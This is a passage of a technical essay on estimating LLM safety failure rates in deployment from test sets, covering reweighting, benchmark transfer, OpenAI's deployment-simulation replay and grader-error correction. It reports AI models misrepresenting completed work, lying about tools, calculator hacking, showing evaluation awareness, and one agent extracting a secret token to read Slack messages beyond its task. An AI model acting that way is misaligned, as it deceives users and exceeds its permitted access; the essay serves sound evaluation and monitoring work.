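Weighting alone did far worse than no correction, most likely because the estimator divides the sum of the weighted ratings by the number of source observations instead of the sum of the weights. This is harmless if the weights average 1. But if they averaged 0.64 and the true mean rating were 70, the estimate would be about 45, an error of 25 points. Guerdan and colleagues don't report the average weight, but random noise can't explain the error of 25.49, which has a standard error of only 0.02.

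They used effective sample size to tune the network that supplies the weights. Multiplying every weight by the same number does not change effective sample size, so this tuning would not have caught a wrong scale.

The doubly robust estimator uses the same formula for its correction but is much less sensitive to the scale of the weights, because it applies them to the outcome model's errors rather than to the ratings. Weights that are 36% too small would lower the weighting estimate by 36% of the average rating, or 25 points. They would shift the doubly robust estimate by 36% of the outcome model's bias, or about 0.3 points if that bias is 0.83. In the worked example, the same mistake would lower the weighted failure rate from 0.59% to 0.38%. Dividing by the sum of the weights prevents this error.

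Much of the data was synthetic. GPT-5 wrote all the ratings treated as human in PRISM, including those that defined the right answer. In the main experiments, the persona ratings were the true ratings with controlled errors added. The DICES ratings came from people, but the researchers imposed the shift between groups and chose which ratings to hide. They also tested DICES with persona ratings generated by real models instead of the artificial ones. GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with the human ratings, compared with 0.23 for GPT-4o mini's, and coverage was better with GPT-5.

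This result should be applied to safety evaluations with caution for two further reasons. First, the shift had little effect on the average rating. The uncorrected estimate was off by only 1.3 points out of 100, whereas a crude failure rate can be ten or more times the deployment rate. Second, the target conversations already contained the chatbot's replies, and the 15 numbers described those replies as well as the prompts. The experiment therefore resembles the situation of a developer who has a new model's replies to real traffic but can't afford to grade them all, which is easier than forecasting from test prompts alone.

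### Scores carried from one benchmark to another

Corrections are easy to check on benchmarks, because researchers can measure a model's true score on both the original problems and the target problems. In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) predicted models' scores on one set of coding problems by reweighting their scores on another. Their method, BIS, converts each prompt into a list of numbers, fits one probability model to the original prompts and another to the target prompts, and uses the ratio of the two probabilities as the weight. They pooled nine benchmarks into two sets, BigCode with 1,140 problems and Evo with 992, and predicted four CodeLlama models' scores on each set from their scores on the other.

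The reported average error for correctness is 1.1 points, but correctness here means CodeBLEU, which measures how closely a program resembles a reference solution, not whether it works. Only the smallest model's programs were tested to see whether they ran correctly, and the predicted pass rates were off by 2.2 and 2.1 points.

Shi and colleagues don't report how well an unweighted average would have done, but one can almost certainly work it out from their tables. If the average score on BigCode is used to predict the average on Evo, the error is the difference between the two. Predicting in the other direction gives the same error with the opposite sign. Two of their comparison methods, linear and ridge regression, show exactly this pattern for all four models, so they appear to have done no better than the unweighted average.

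| CodeLlama model | BIS error, BigCode to Evo | BIS error, Evo to BigCode | Apparent unweighted error, either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 13B | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 34B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| 70B | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

On this reading, weighting reduced the average error from about 1.7 points to 1.1, but made the predictions worse for the smallest and largest models. There was little to correct, since both sets consist of similar coding tasks and their averages never differed by more than 3.4 points.

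Some of BIS's own results show nearly the same mirror-image pattern. Its predicted pass rates were 2.2 points too low in one direction and 2.1 too high in the other, and its predicted security scores were 3.7 to 4.0 points too low in one direction and 4.0 to 4.3 too high in the other. For these measures, the weights seem to have barely moved the estimate from the plain average.

The 1.1-point result also depends on how BIS handles extreme weights. It lowers every weight above the 90th percentile to that percentile, then rescales all the weights. Shi and colleagues tried four other cutoffs, which gave average errors between 2.2 and 2.8 points, worse than the apparent result without weighting. They chose the 90th percentile after comparing the predictions with the true scores. A developer forecasting a deployment rate doesn't know the true rate yet, so they can't choose a cutoff this way. The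 predictions were also unstable with small samples, with errors reaching 17 points when each set had 100 randomly chosen problems.

CodeLlama dates from 2023 and is far behind current models. Shi and colleagues chose older models to reduce the chance that the models had trained on the benchmark problems.

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, tested what happens when a model has probably seen the original problems. They expected GPT-4.1's training data to include MATH, a public collection of competition problems, but not MATH-Perturb, which contains altered versions. The "simple" alterations change surface details such as the numbers, while the "hard" ones change the reasoning needed for a solution. Lin and colleagues used a doubly robust estimator to predict GPT-4.1's performance on each altered set from its performance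 on MATH. Both estimates were too high, and the error was larger for the hard set.

A problem's text does not show whether a model saw the problem in training, so no covariate taken from the text can fully account for this. Most of the text representations that Lin and colleagues tried also did not capture the change in reasoning. These representations gave an overlap statistic close to 1 between MATH and the hard set, which Lin and colleagues interpreted as almost perfect overlap. In the general form of their method, this statistic is the average squared weight, so a value near 1 means the weights are nearly equal and the effective sample size is close to the full number of problems. A developer who saw this value would probably have trusted the estimate. GPT-4.1's own representation of the text showed a much larger difference between the sets.

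Lin and colleagues propose reporting a worst case that grows with the assumed strength of the unmeasured variables. It reaches the true performance if that strength is set high enough, but they used the answers from the altered sets to find out how high it had to be.

Safety tests could have the same problem. If a developer has trained a model to refuse published jailbreaks, the model may pass a test made of them and still fail on new ones with the same topic, language and length. Standardising by those three covariates would then give a failure rate that is too low.

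### Ratings that users volunteer

Morandi and Viswanathan's study of user feedback shows how much corrected rates depend on conditional exchangeability, because they could vary how badly that assumption was violated. They took 20,000 chatbot responses that GPT-4 had scored and counted a score of 7 out of 10 or higher as satisfactory, which made the true satisfaction rate 62.5%. They then simulated which users would leave a rating. Satisfied users left one 2% to 12% of the time, depending on the topic. Dissatisfied users did so more often, by a factor that also varied by topic, up to a set maximum.

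The table compares ordinary standardisation by topic with the *informed* model, which starts from rough outside estimates of how often satisfied users respond and how much more often dissatisfied users do. Errors are in percentage points.

| Maximum response ratio, dissatisfied to satisfied | No correction | Standardised by topic | Informed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
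| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

In the first row, only the topic affects who leaves a rating, so conditional exchangeability given topic holds and standardisation is almost exact. That assumption fails when satisfaction also affects who responds. For example, if 62.5% of the users in a topic are satisfied but dissatisfied users respond five times as often, only 25% of that topic's ratings will be positive, and reweighting the topics can't correct that error.

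The informed model did better in the last three rows, but its estimates were imprecise. At a maximum ratio of 10, it estimated that 55% of responses were satisfactory, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. Partial pooling without the outside figures gave a much narrower interval, 33% to 40%, which excluded the true value. In 50 repetitions with different random draws, the informed model's interval contained the true value every time and the other model's interval never did. But in the first row the informed model did worst of the three, because it assumed a difference in response rates that did not exist.

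The outside figures were also unusually good. The informed model's starting value for satisfied users was 7%, exactly their average response rate in the simulation. A real company would have to estimate that rate from the feedback it receives, which also depends on the unknown quality. About 17% of the simulated conversations received a rating, while Morandi and Viswanathan put the share in real products at 0.5% to 5%.

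They also dropped 49% of the responses because their clustering algorithm could not assign the prompts to a topic. For a developer, this would be a large overlap problem, since unusual prompts are the most likely to fall outside every cluster. The estimate would apply only to the half of the traffic that remained.

### The missing comparison with production

No published study appears to have standardised a safety failure rate to a company's traffic and compared the result with the rate observed after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares 60 predicted rates with observed ones, but it made the predictions by replaying real conversations. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* forecasts incidents from a test set, but doesn't adjust for the mix of prompts in the traffic. Corrected estimates are easier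 to check in medicine, because hospital records can contain outcomes for the target population. Ulichney and Coston used such records to compare their corrected estimates with the true error.

An AI company could run the equivalent experiment with data it already collects.

1. Before release, the company fixes the definition of each failure, the grader and the list of covariates. The list should include writing style as well as topic, language, length and tool access. Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, had a language model rewrite benchmark prompts as 1,200 imaginary people might have phrased them. Most of the resulting styles lowered the scores of the models tested, even though the rewritten prompts still contained the information needed for the answer. Truong and colleagues have yet to confirm this with real users.

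2. The company grades the new model on its usual test prompts and takes the mix of covariates from the previous model's traffic. It then records its predictions for each type of failure, including the crude rate, the standardised rate, a doubly robust estimate and the share of traffic that the test doesn't cover. Recording them in advance prevents the company from choosing a weight cutoff that happens to give the right answer.

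3. After release, the same grader marks a random sample of the new model's real responses. If the true failure rate is 0.59%, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 59 failures and give a 95% interval of roughly 0.44% to 0.74%. Rarer failures need far more. At the 0.056% that OpenAI estimated for harassment in GPT-5.5, the company would have to grade about 180,000 responses to find 100 failures.

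4. The company compares each prediction with the observed rate, and also with the previous model's observed rate. The second comparison matters because a correction can be much better than the crude rate and still be less accurate than assuming that nothing has changed since the last release.

5. The company looks for the source of any error. Repeating the calculation with the new model's actual traffic shows how much of the error came from a change in what users sent. Comparing failure rates in testing and deployment within each group of prompts tests conditional exchangeability. The failures in groups with no test prompts show how much the lack of overlap mattered.

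In the worked example with hidden conversation lengths, step 5 would point to a missing covariate among the ordinary prompts, because the model would fail more often than predicted only on those prompts.

A single accurate prediction could be luck, so the company would need to repeat the experiment. If it predicted the rates of 20 types of failure for each of three releases, it would have 60 predictions, and about 57 of their 95% intervals should contain the true rate. This would be a weaker test than 60 independent predictions, because failures of different types come from the same models and much of the same traffic.

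Outside researchers could run a smaller version without access to a company's data. They could grade an open-weight model on a public safety benchmark, standardise its failure rate to the mix of prompts in WildChat, and then generate and grade the model's replies to the WildChat prompts. The last step is feasible, since Sheahan and Carroll have already replayed WildChat prompts. This would test the choice of covariates and the overlap between the two sets of prompts, but it would miss any effect of the live product, such as broken tools or changes to the system prompt.

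The researchers could also test the correction on shifts between groups of real prompts. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) built 192 pairs of datasets from real user prompts, each pair containing two different distributions, to measure how much such shifts reduce performance. The same pairs could show whether reweighting the results from one dataset predicts the failure rate in the other.

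## Is it better to replay real conversations than to correct a test set?

Medical researchers standardise trial results because they can't observe how the new drug would have affected patients outside the trial. They may know every patient's age and illnesses, but they can't go back and give last year's patients the drug. An AI developer can do something close to that by running a new model on the prompts that users sent last month, if it has stored them. It can then grade the replies and count the failures, without an outcome model or standardisation weights.

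Suppose the developer in the worked example replays 1,000 prompts drawn at random from the traffic. If the true failure rate is 0.59%, the estimate has a standard error of 0.24 percentage points, half that of the corrected rate from 1,000 test prompts. Replaying also accounts for characteristics that nobody recorded. In the example with hidden conversation lengths, long conversations would appear in the sample about as often as in the traffic, so replaying would give about 1.73%, the true rate, whereas standardisation gave 0.59%.

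Developers and evaluators can't always replay real conversations. Outside evaluators rarely have the text of a company's traffic, and public archives such as WildChat are an imperfect substitute. If experts have to grade every reply by hand, a company may only be able to afford grading the test set it had already planned to use. Some prompts depend on files, websites or tools whose earlier state nobody can restore, and a feature that hasn't launched has no conversations to replay. In these cases the developer still needs a corrected failure rate from a test set.

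### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI calls its version of replay "deployment simulation". *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) summarises its six steps.

1. The researchers sample recent conversations with the previous model and remove account details and other identifying information.
2. They delete the last reply in each conversation and keep everything before it, which they call the prefix.
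3. The new model writes a reply to each prefix.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
5. Graders count the known kinds of failure. With $K$ failures in $N$ replies, the forecast is $(K+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$, so a category with no failures doesn't get a forecast of exactly zero.
6. After release, the same graders mark a sample of the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

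Replaying real conversations in effect makes the covariates $X$ the whole input. Overlap holds for everything users sent to the old model, and conditional exchangeability holds to the extent that the replay reproduces the live product's conditions.

The earlier turns of each conversation still contain the old model's replies. The new model might have answered differently and led the user to ask something else, which the replay can't show. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns instead of one.

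The audit in step 4 lets replay find failures that nobody was looking for, whereas standardisation can only correct the rate of a failure that a grader already checks for. GPT-5.1 introduced the fake searches known as calculator hacking, and the researchers found that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed them before release. This is one fairly common failure, identified in hindsight, so it is weak evidence of how many others an audit would catch.

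### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 came from the deployment of GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 in 20 categories. Eleven covered disallowed content, and nine covered misaligned behaviour and evaluation awareness. They made the forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively.

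The median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5, and the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easier to get when some failures are hundreds of times as common as others, because the predictions only have to be roughly right for each category. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies.

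| Category | Observed for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The replay predicted almost exactly the threefold rise in lying about tools. It also predicted that calculator hacking would become less common, but the rate rose to 21 times the predicted level.

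A developer could also skip the replay and assume that the new model will fail as often as the last one. The researchers compared the two methods with a score that measures how surprising the observed counts would be if each forecast were right. Replay had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test for an improvement gave p = 0.66. Three categories largely determine that average. Replay scored much worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and much better on lying about tools. The score gives common failures more weight, so a twofold error on fabricated facts worsens the score far more than a threefold error on extremism.

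Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the median error is a factor of 1.47 for replay and 1.53 for assuming that rates don't change. In the ten categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the medians are 1.5 and 2.6 respectively. In the other ten, they are 1.4 and 1.2.

OpenAI emphasises the categories with large changes, because a company most needs to know about those before a release. That is reasonable, but it biases the comparison against the assumption of no change, which is by definition wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in every one of those categories. A developer also doesn't know in advance which categories will change that much.

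The better evidence for replay is that it predicted the direction of change more often than OpenAI's challenging prompts did. The researchers tested both methods on 27 changes, covering nine categories of disallowed content across three successive pairs of models. Replay got 20 directions right and the challenging prompts got 16. Among the 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold, replay got 12 right (92%) and the challenging prompts got seven (54%).

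Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concerned extremism. No model failed any of the test prompts in that category, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, replay was right in nine cases out of ten and the challenging prompts in seven. Replay still did better, but there are few cases, and several involve the same category in successive models.

### Converting test scores into deployment rates

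The researchers also needed a way to turn failure rates on the challenging prompts into forecasts of deployment rates. For each category $c$, they took the three earlier models and fitted a straight line between the logarithms of the two rates:

$$\log q_c = \alpha_c \log x_c + \beta_c.$$

Here $x_c$ is the failure rate on the challenging prompts and $q_c$ is the rate in deployment. If a model fails a test 300 times as often as in use, $\beta_c$ accounts for that ratio. The slope $\alpha_c$ determines how much the forecast changes with the test rate. With a slope of 1, halving the test rate halves the forecast.

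This log-log calibration corrects a test result without any covariates. It works if the relationship between the test and deployment failure rates stays the same for the next model, even if the developer doesn't know why the test is harder than ordinary use. But it needs observed deployment rates for several past models, in the same category and with a comparable grader. Standardisation doesn't need past deployment rates, so a company can use it for its first product or for a newly defined failure.

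The line has two parameters and is fitted to only three points, one for each model. For violent wrongdoing, the models failed 1.8%, 4.1% and 2.1% of the challenging prompts, and their failure rates in deployment were 35, 20 and 25 per 100,000. The model with the highest failure rate on the test had the lowest in deployment, so the fitted slope is about −0.6, and a higher test failure rate leads to a lower forecast. The fitted slope for sexual content is also negative.

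Correcting a test set is also difficult when the model never fails on it. GPT-5.4 passed every challenging prompt on non-violent wrongdoing, and the calibrated forecast was 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The observed rate was 11.4, and replaying real conversations predicted 12.0.

Replay scored better than one simple way of correcting a very selective test in six of the nine categories. Standardising a broader test set by topic, language, length and tool access might have scored better than that simple correction.

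### The late update and the corrected errors

The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two errors in the comparison methods. The table compares replay's average score with that of each alternative at the three stages.

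| Stage | Against assuming no change | Against calibrated challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | Worse (p = 0.64) | Better (p = 0.13) |
| Updated before seeing outcomes | Better (p = 0.20) | Better (p = 0.006) |
| After correcting the errors | Worse (p = 0.66) | Better (p = 0.047) |

The update didn't let the team tune its forecasts to the answers. But a developer deciding whether to release a model only has the forecasts made before release, and those didn't clearly beat either alternative.

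One error was a typing mistake. The team had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. Recalculating the score shows that this one number accounts for the whole shift from p = 0.20 to p = 0.66. The other error had made the challenging prompts look weaker. The researchers reported both corrections although both hurt their method, and they do not treat the final p = 0.047 as confirmation.

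### Separating the sources of error

A forecast can fail because users send different prompts to the new model, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the live product. To separate the two, the researchers ran the replay again after release, using the new model's own traffic. Let $A$ be the failure rate when the new model replays the old model's traffic, $B$ the rate when it replays its own, and $C$ the rate observed in use. Then

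$$\frac{A}{C} = \frac{A}{B} \times \frac{B}{C}.$$

$A/B$ measures the effect of changed traffic, and $B/C$ the effect of a mismatch between the replay and the product. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ were 16, 20 and 30 per 100,000, the mismatch would have lowered the forecast by a third, and changed traffic would have lowered it by a further 20%. The two effects can cancel, so a small total error doesn't prove that both are small.

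The researchers suspect that the mismatch behind GPT-5.4's largest errors arose mainly because they generated replies with different software from the live product's, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging for replay, because engineers can improve software but can't control what users ask.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives some evidence of the improvement. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2, and most of the larger errors were in rare categories where chance could explain them. However, this check covered only disallowed content. The 21-fold error involved a browser tool and was in a category that the check left out.

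The GPT-5.6 card doesn't compare OpenAI's earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened, because the method had changed too much. The GPT-5.5 card had estimated 56 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. The new card forecasts 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, and finds no significant difference in harassment between Sol and GPT-5.5. The estimate for GPT-5.5 must therefore have fallen severalfold, probably because of changes to the replay, the grader or the sample of traffic. A reader who compared the two cards directly might have credited the drop to the new model.

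### Comparing one simulation with another

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI avoided this problem by running both models on the same GPT-5.5 conversations and reporting the difference. If the replay misses half of each model's failures, the ratio of their failure rates is still correct. The replay predicted about the same number of violations overall for GPT-5.6 Sol as for GPT-5.5, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns and disallowed mental-health responses falling from 0.03% to 0.02%. The test used a significance level of 0.1 and did not correct for multiple comparisons, so one false positive would be normal with ten categories.

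A developer could go a step further and multiply the old model's observed rate by the simulated ratio:

$$\text{forecast} = \text{old observed rate} \times \frac{\text{new simulated rate}}{\text{old simulated rate}}.$$

GPT-5.2's simulated harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000, and its observed rate was 56.0. Scaling GPT-5.4's simulated rate of 36.5 by the same ratio gives an adjusted forecast of 54.4, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's observed rate of 63.4 than the unadjusted 36.5.

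Applying this adjustment to all 27 changes in disallowed content lowers the median error from about 1.55-fold to 1.4-fold, but raises the largest error from fourfold to about elevenfold. The elevenfold error was for extremism in GPT-5.1, where the previous model's observed rate was only 0.1 per 100,000, too low to be a reliable starting point. The adjustment also fails if the replay distorts one model's behaviour more than the other's, as it might when only one has learned to misuse a tool.

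### Changing traffic and missing users

The failure rate being forecast changes over time. The researchers tracked weekly failure rates and found that the typical category varied more within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, though in the categories that varied most, the change of model mattered more. Some of the weekly variation may come from changes to the system prompt rather than from users, but the variation still suggests that the most recent conversations are the best ones to replay.

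Variation over time also limits how accurate any forecast can be. The GPT-5.4 outcomes came from a two-week window starting a week after release, and a different two weeks would have given somewhat different results. A standardised rate has the same weakness because its traffic shares also come from a particular period.

The study left out enterprise customers, traffic through OpenAI's programming interface (API), conversations with attachments, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, which leaves structural gaps in the replay. People who withhold permission may well discuss more sensitive subjects, and software built on the API may send prompts that no one would type into a chat window. The check after release excluded the same traffic, so even a perfect match between forecast and outcome would not show whether the forecast holds for that traffic.

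### Simulating the tools

Replaying an ordinary chat requires only the text. An agent that edits files or searches the web also needs systems to act on, and the results of its tool calls depend on each other. Rebuilding every outside system as it was during the original conversation is impractical, and connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

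OpenAI's solution is to have another language model invent the tools' responses. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, in which GPT-5.4 had done the work and GPT-5.5 now replayed the final turn. They gave the simulating model four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that a repeated tool call could get the same result, including any error
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulating model could run commands
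- a searchable database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, they showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the real final turn and the replayed one, and asked which was real. The judge picked replays made with none of this help 11.6% of the time, and replays made with all four kinds 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give. A poor judge would also guess, although the researchers worked on improving the judge as well as the simulator. As a further check, GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, and its rates of misaligned behaviour were close to those in the real ones.

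OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. If the flags are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the reduction in flagged replays from Sol to Astra is about 30% to 69%, so Astra very probably does get flagged less often on these tasks.

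The rate of 34 in 54,218 may not be a good forecast for customers. OpenAI used only its own staff's tasks, and only those whose files and conversation it could recover. The judge picked Astra's replay as the real session 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was somewhat easier to spot than in the earlier experiment. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI removed every task on which either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

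### Combining replay with correction

For common failures in an existing chat product, a developer with access to the traffic should replay it. A random sample of traffic has the right mix of prompts, even for features that nobody thought to record. A test set is better for studying dangerous requests. In the worked example, 1,000 random traffic prompts would contain about two adversarial ones, too few to show how the model handles attacks.

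The developer can get most of both benefits by choosing which stored prompts to replay and then weighting the results. The weight for each kind of prompt is its share of the target divided by its share of the replayed sample.

Suppose the developer replays 600 ordinary prompts, 300 sensitive ones and 100 adversarial ones, all from real traffic. The standard error of the overall rate is 0.28 points, compared with 0.24 for a purely random sample. The replay should produce about ten failures on adversarial prompts, whereas a random sample would be unlikely to produce even one.

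These are the same weights that correct a test set, but the assumption behind them is now much safer. The developer drew the replayed prompts at random within each kind, so the sensitive ones, for example, are typical of sensitive prompts in the traffic. If the prompts were handwritten, the developer would have to assume they were typical.

One replayed sample can also provide several estimates. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that uses a single probability sample to estimate how common harmful content is on an online platform, broken down by region, age of the content and the part of the platform where people see it. A developer could similarly weight one set of graded replays to represent a particular country or product, provided the stored traffic contains enough of its prompts.

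Reweighting can also adjust replays of old traffic for expected changes in use. Suppose agentic tool use made up 10% of last month's prompts and the developer expects it to reach 20% after the release. Agentic replays then get a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 0.89. With 10,000 replays, the effective sample size is 9,000, a much smaller proportional loss than with the test set, where 1,000 prompts had an effective sample size of 221. If the failure rate is 5% on agentic prompts and 0.59% on the rest, the forecast rises from 1.03% to 1.47%.

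This works because last month's traffic already contained agentic prompts. If tool use is new, replay can estimate the failure rate only for existing uses, and the developer has to estimate the rest from written agentic tasks. The developer should then use real traffic from the first weeks after launch to check the assumed amount of tool use and how closely the written tasks resemble actual use.

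## How reliable is a corrected rate when failures are rare?

In the worked example, before the agentic traffic appeared, the corrected failure rate was 0.59% with a standard error of 0.48 percentage points. The usual 95% interval would run from −0.34% to 1.52%, which includes impossible negative rates. An exact binomial interval avoids this. For one failure in 200 ordinary prompts, it runs from 0.01% to 2.75%. If we treat the rates for the other two groups as known, this puts the deployment rate between about 0.13% and 2.7%, or roughly 1,300 to 27,000 failures per million user prompts.

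### Which prompts to grade

The squared standard error is a sum over the groups,

$$SE^2 = \sum_g \frac{s_g^2\,m_g(1-m_g)}{n_g},$$

where $s_g$ is a group's share of the traffic, $m_g$ its failure rate and $n_g$ the number of graded prompts. Ordinary prompts account for 99.3% of the total.

Grading one more prompt in a group lowers the total by about $s_g^2\,m_g(1-m_g)/n_g^2$. With the developer's current test set, an extra ordinary prompt helps about 78,000 times as much as an extra adversarial one. The best allocation of a fixed number of prompts is the one at which an extra prompt would help equally in every group, which happens when

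$$n_g \propto s_g\sqrt{m_g(1-m_g)}.$$

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. Each group gets prompts in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes (*TS-Neyman*, 2026).

| | Current test set | Neyman allocation | Random sample of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200 | 902 | 950 |
| Sensitive | 300 | 90 | 48 |
| Adversarial | 500 | 8 | 2 |
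| Standard error (points) | 0.475 | 0.235 | 0.242 |

The best allocation of test prompts halves the error, but it is hardly better than a random sample. Adversarial prompts fail 20 times as often as ordinary ones, but the standard deviation of their outcomes is only about four times as large, and ordinary prompts are 475 times as common in the traffic. Filling a test set with adversarial prompts therefore finds failures but adds little to the precision of the estimated overall rate.

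Selecting for failures does help if the developer can identify beforehand where most failures in real traffic occur. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of ordinary prompts, and the model fails on 40% of those and 0.1% of the rest. The failure rate on ordinary prompts is still 0.5%. The best allocation of 1,000 prompts is now 111 flagged ordinary prompts, 714 unflagged ones, 161 sensitive and 14 adversarial. The developer would expect about 50 failures instead of the six in a random sample, and the standard error would fall to 0.13 percentage points. A random sample would need about 3,400 prompts to reach the same standard error.

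Neyman allocation depends on failure rates the developer doesn't know yet. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) estimates where outcomes will vary most by running a second model ten times on each prompt and measuring how much its answers differ in meaning. *TS-Neyman* instead updates the allocation as graded results come in. Updating is risky when failures are rare. A pilot of 100 ordinary prompts has a 61% chance of containing no failures. A developer who took that result literally would estimate a standard deviation of zero and grade no more ordinary prompts, even though they make up 95% of the traffic.

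Minimising the standard error is also not always the right goal. A developer might grade prompts one at a time until there is enough evidence to decide whether to adopt a model update. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) shows that, in this setting, Neyman allocation can assign too few labels to the prompts that most limit how quickly evidence builds up.

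### Sampling with known probabilities

Pinterest has measured policy-violating content in this way every day for more than a year. Its system, described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, is more likely to select items with more views and higher risk scores from existing safety models. A small constant added to the score keeps every viewed item eligible, and new items without a score get a typical one. A language model then labels the sampled items.

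The risk score affects only which items the system samples. The system corrects for the unequal sampling by dividing each item's contribution by its probability of selection. In the classifier example, flagged ordinary prompts are about 15 times as likely to be sampled as unflagged ones, so each counts about a fifteenth as much.

These are inverse-odds weights in another form, but the developer sets the selection probabilities and so doesn't have to estimate them. A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. If the classifier misses a type of failure, those failures can still be sampled among the unflagged prompts, and each one sampled raises the estimate by 0.13 points.

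In three policy areas, using risk scores to choose samples gave Pinterest 6 to 11 times the share of violations it would get from sampling by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the system can detect weekly changes of about 5% to 6.5% in the violation rate, if errors on different days are independent. Daily intervals are still wide for very rare violations, so Pinterest takes larger samples or pools a week of data. In many policy areas, inconsistent labelling and changes in topic, which more labels would not fix, contribute more to daily variation than sampling error does.

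### What grader errors do to a low rate

Up to this point, a failure has meant whatever the grader marked as one. Now suppose the true failure rate in deployment is 0.59%, and an automated grader catches 90% of failures (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses (its false positive rate). The share of responses it marks as failures is

$$0.90 \times 0.59\% + 0.01 \times 99.41\% = 1.53\%.$$

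When the grader reports a failure rate of 1.53%, about two thirds of the failures it flags are false alarms. On the original evaluation set, where the true rate is 5.7%, the same grader would report 6.1%, so a developer who checked it there would see little wrong. Improvements also become hard to see. If the next model fails half as often, the reported rate falls only from 1.53% to 1.26%.

Write $v$ for the share of responses the grader marks as failures, $t$ for its sensitivity and $f$ for its false positive rate. Then $v = t\theta + f(1-\theta)$, and solving for the true rate $\theta$ gives

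$$\theta = \frac{v-f}{t-f} = \frac{1.53\%-1\%}{90\%-1\%} = 0.59\%.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt it to automated graders and include the uncertainty in $t$ and $f$, which people have to estimate by checking some responses themselves. With $n$ automatically graded responses, $m_0$ checked responses that were acceptable and $m_1$ that were failures, the variance is approximately

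$$\frac{1}{(t-f)^2}\left[\frac{v(1-v)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \theta^2\frac{t(1-t)}{m_1}\right].$$

When failures are rare, the middle term, which comes from uncertainty in $f$, takes the most checking to reduce. Checking 1,000 acceptable responses leaves a standard error of 0.35 points from $f$, and reducing that to 0.06 points, a tenth of the failure rate, would take about 35,000 responses. The standard error from $t$ is only 0.02 points after checking 100 failures.

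When failures are rare, the developer may do better without the automated grader. If people check 1,000 random responses and count the failures, the standard error is 0.24 percentage points. If they use the same 1,000 responses to correct an unlimited number of automated grades, it is 0.36 points. The correction is more precise only if the grader's false positive rate falls to about 0.4%. Lee and colleagues compared seven automated graders on Chatbot Arena and found none accurate enough to beat human grading alone, although one did so on an easier benchmark.

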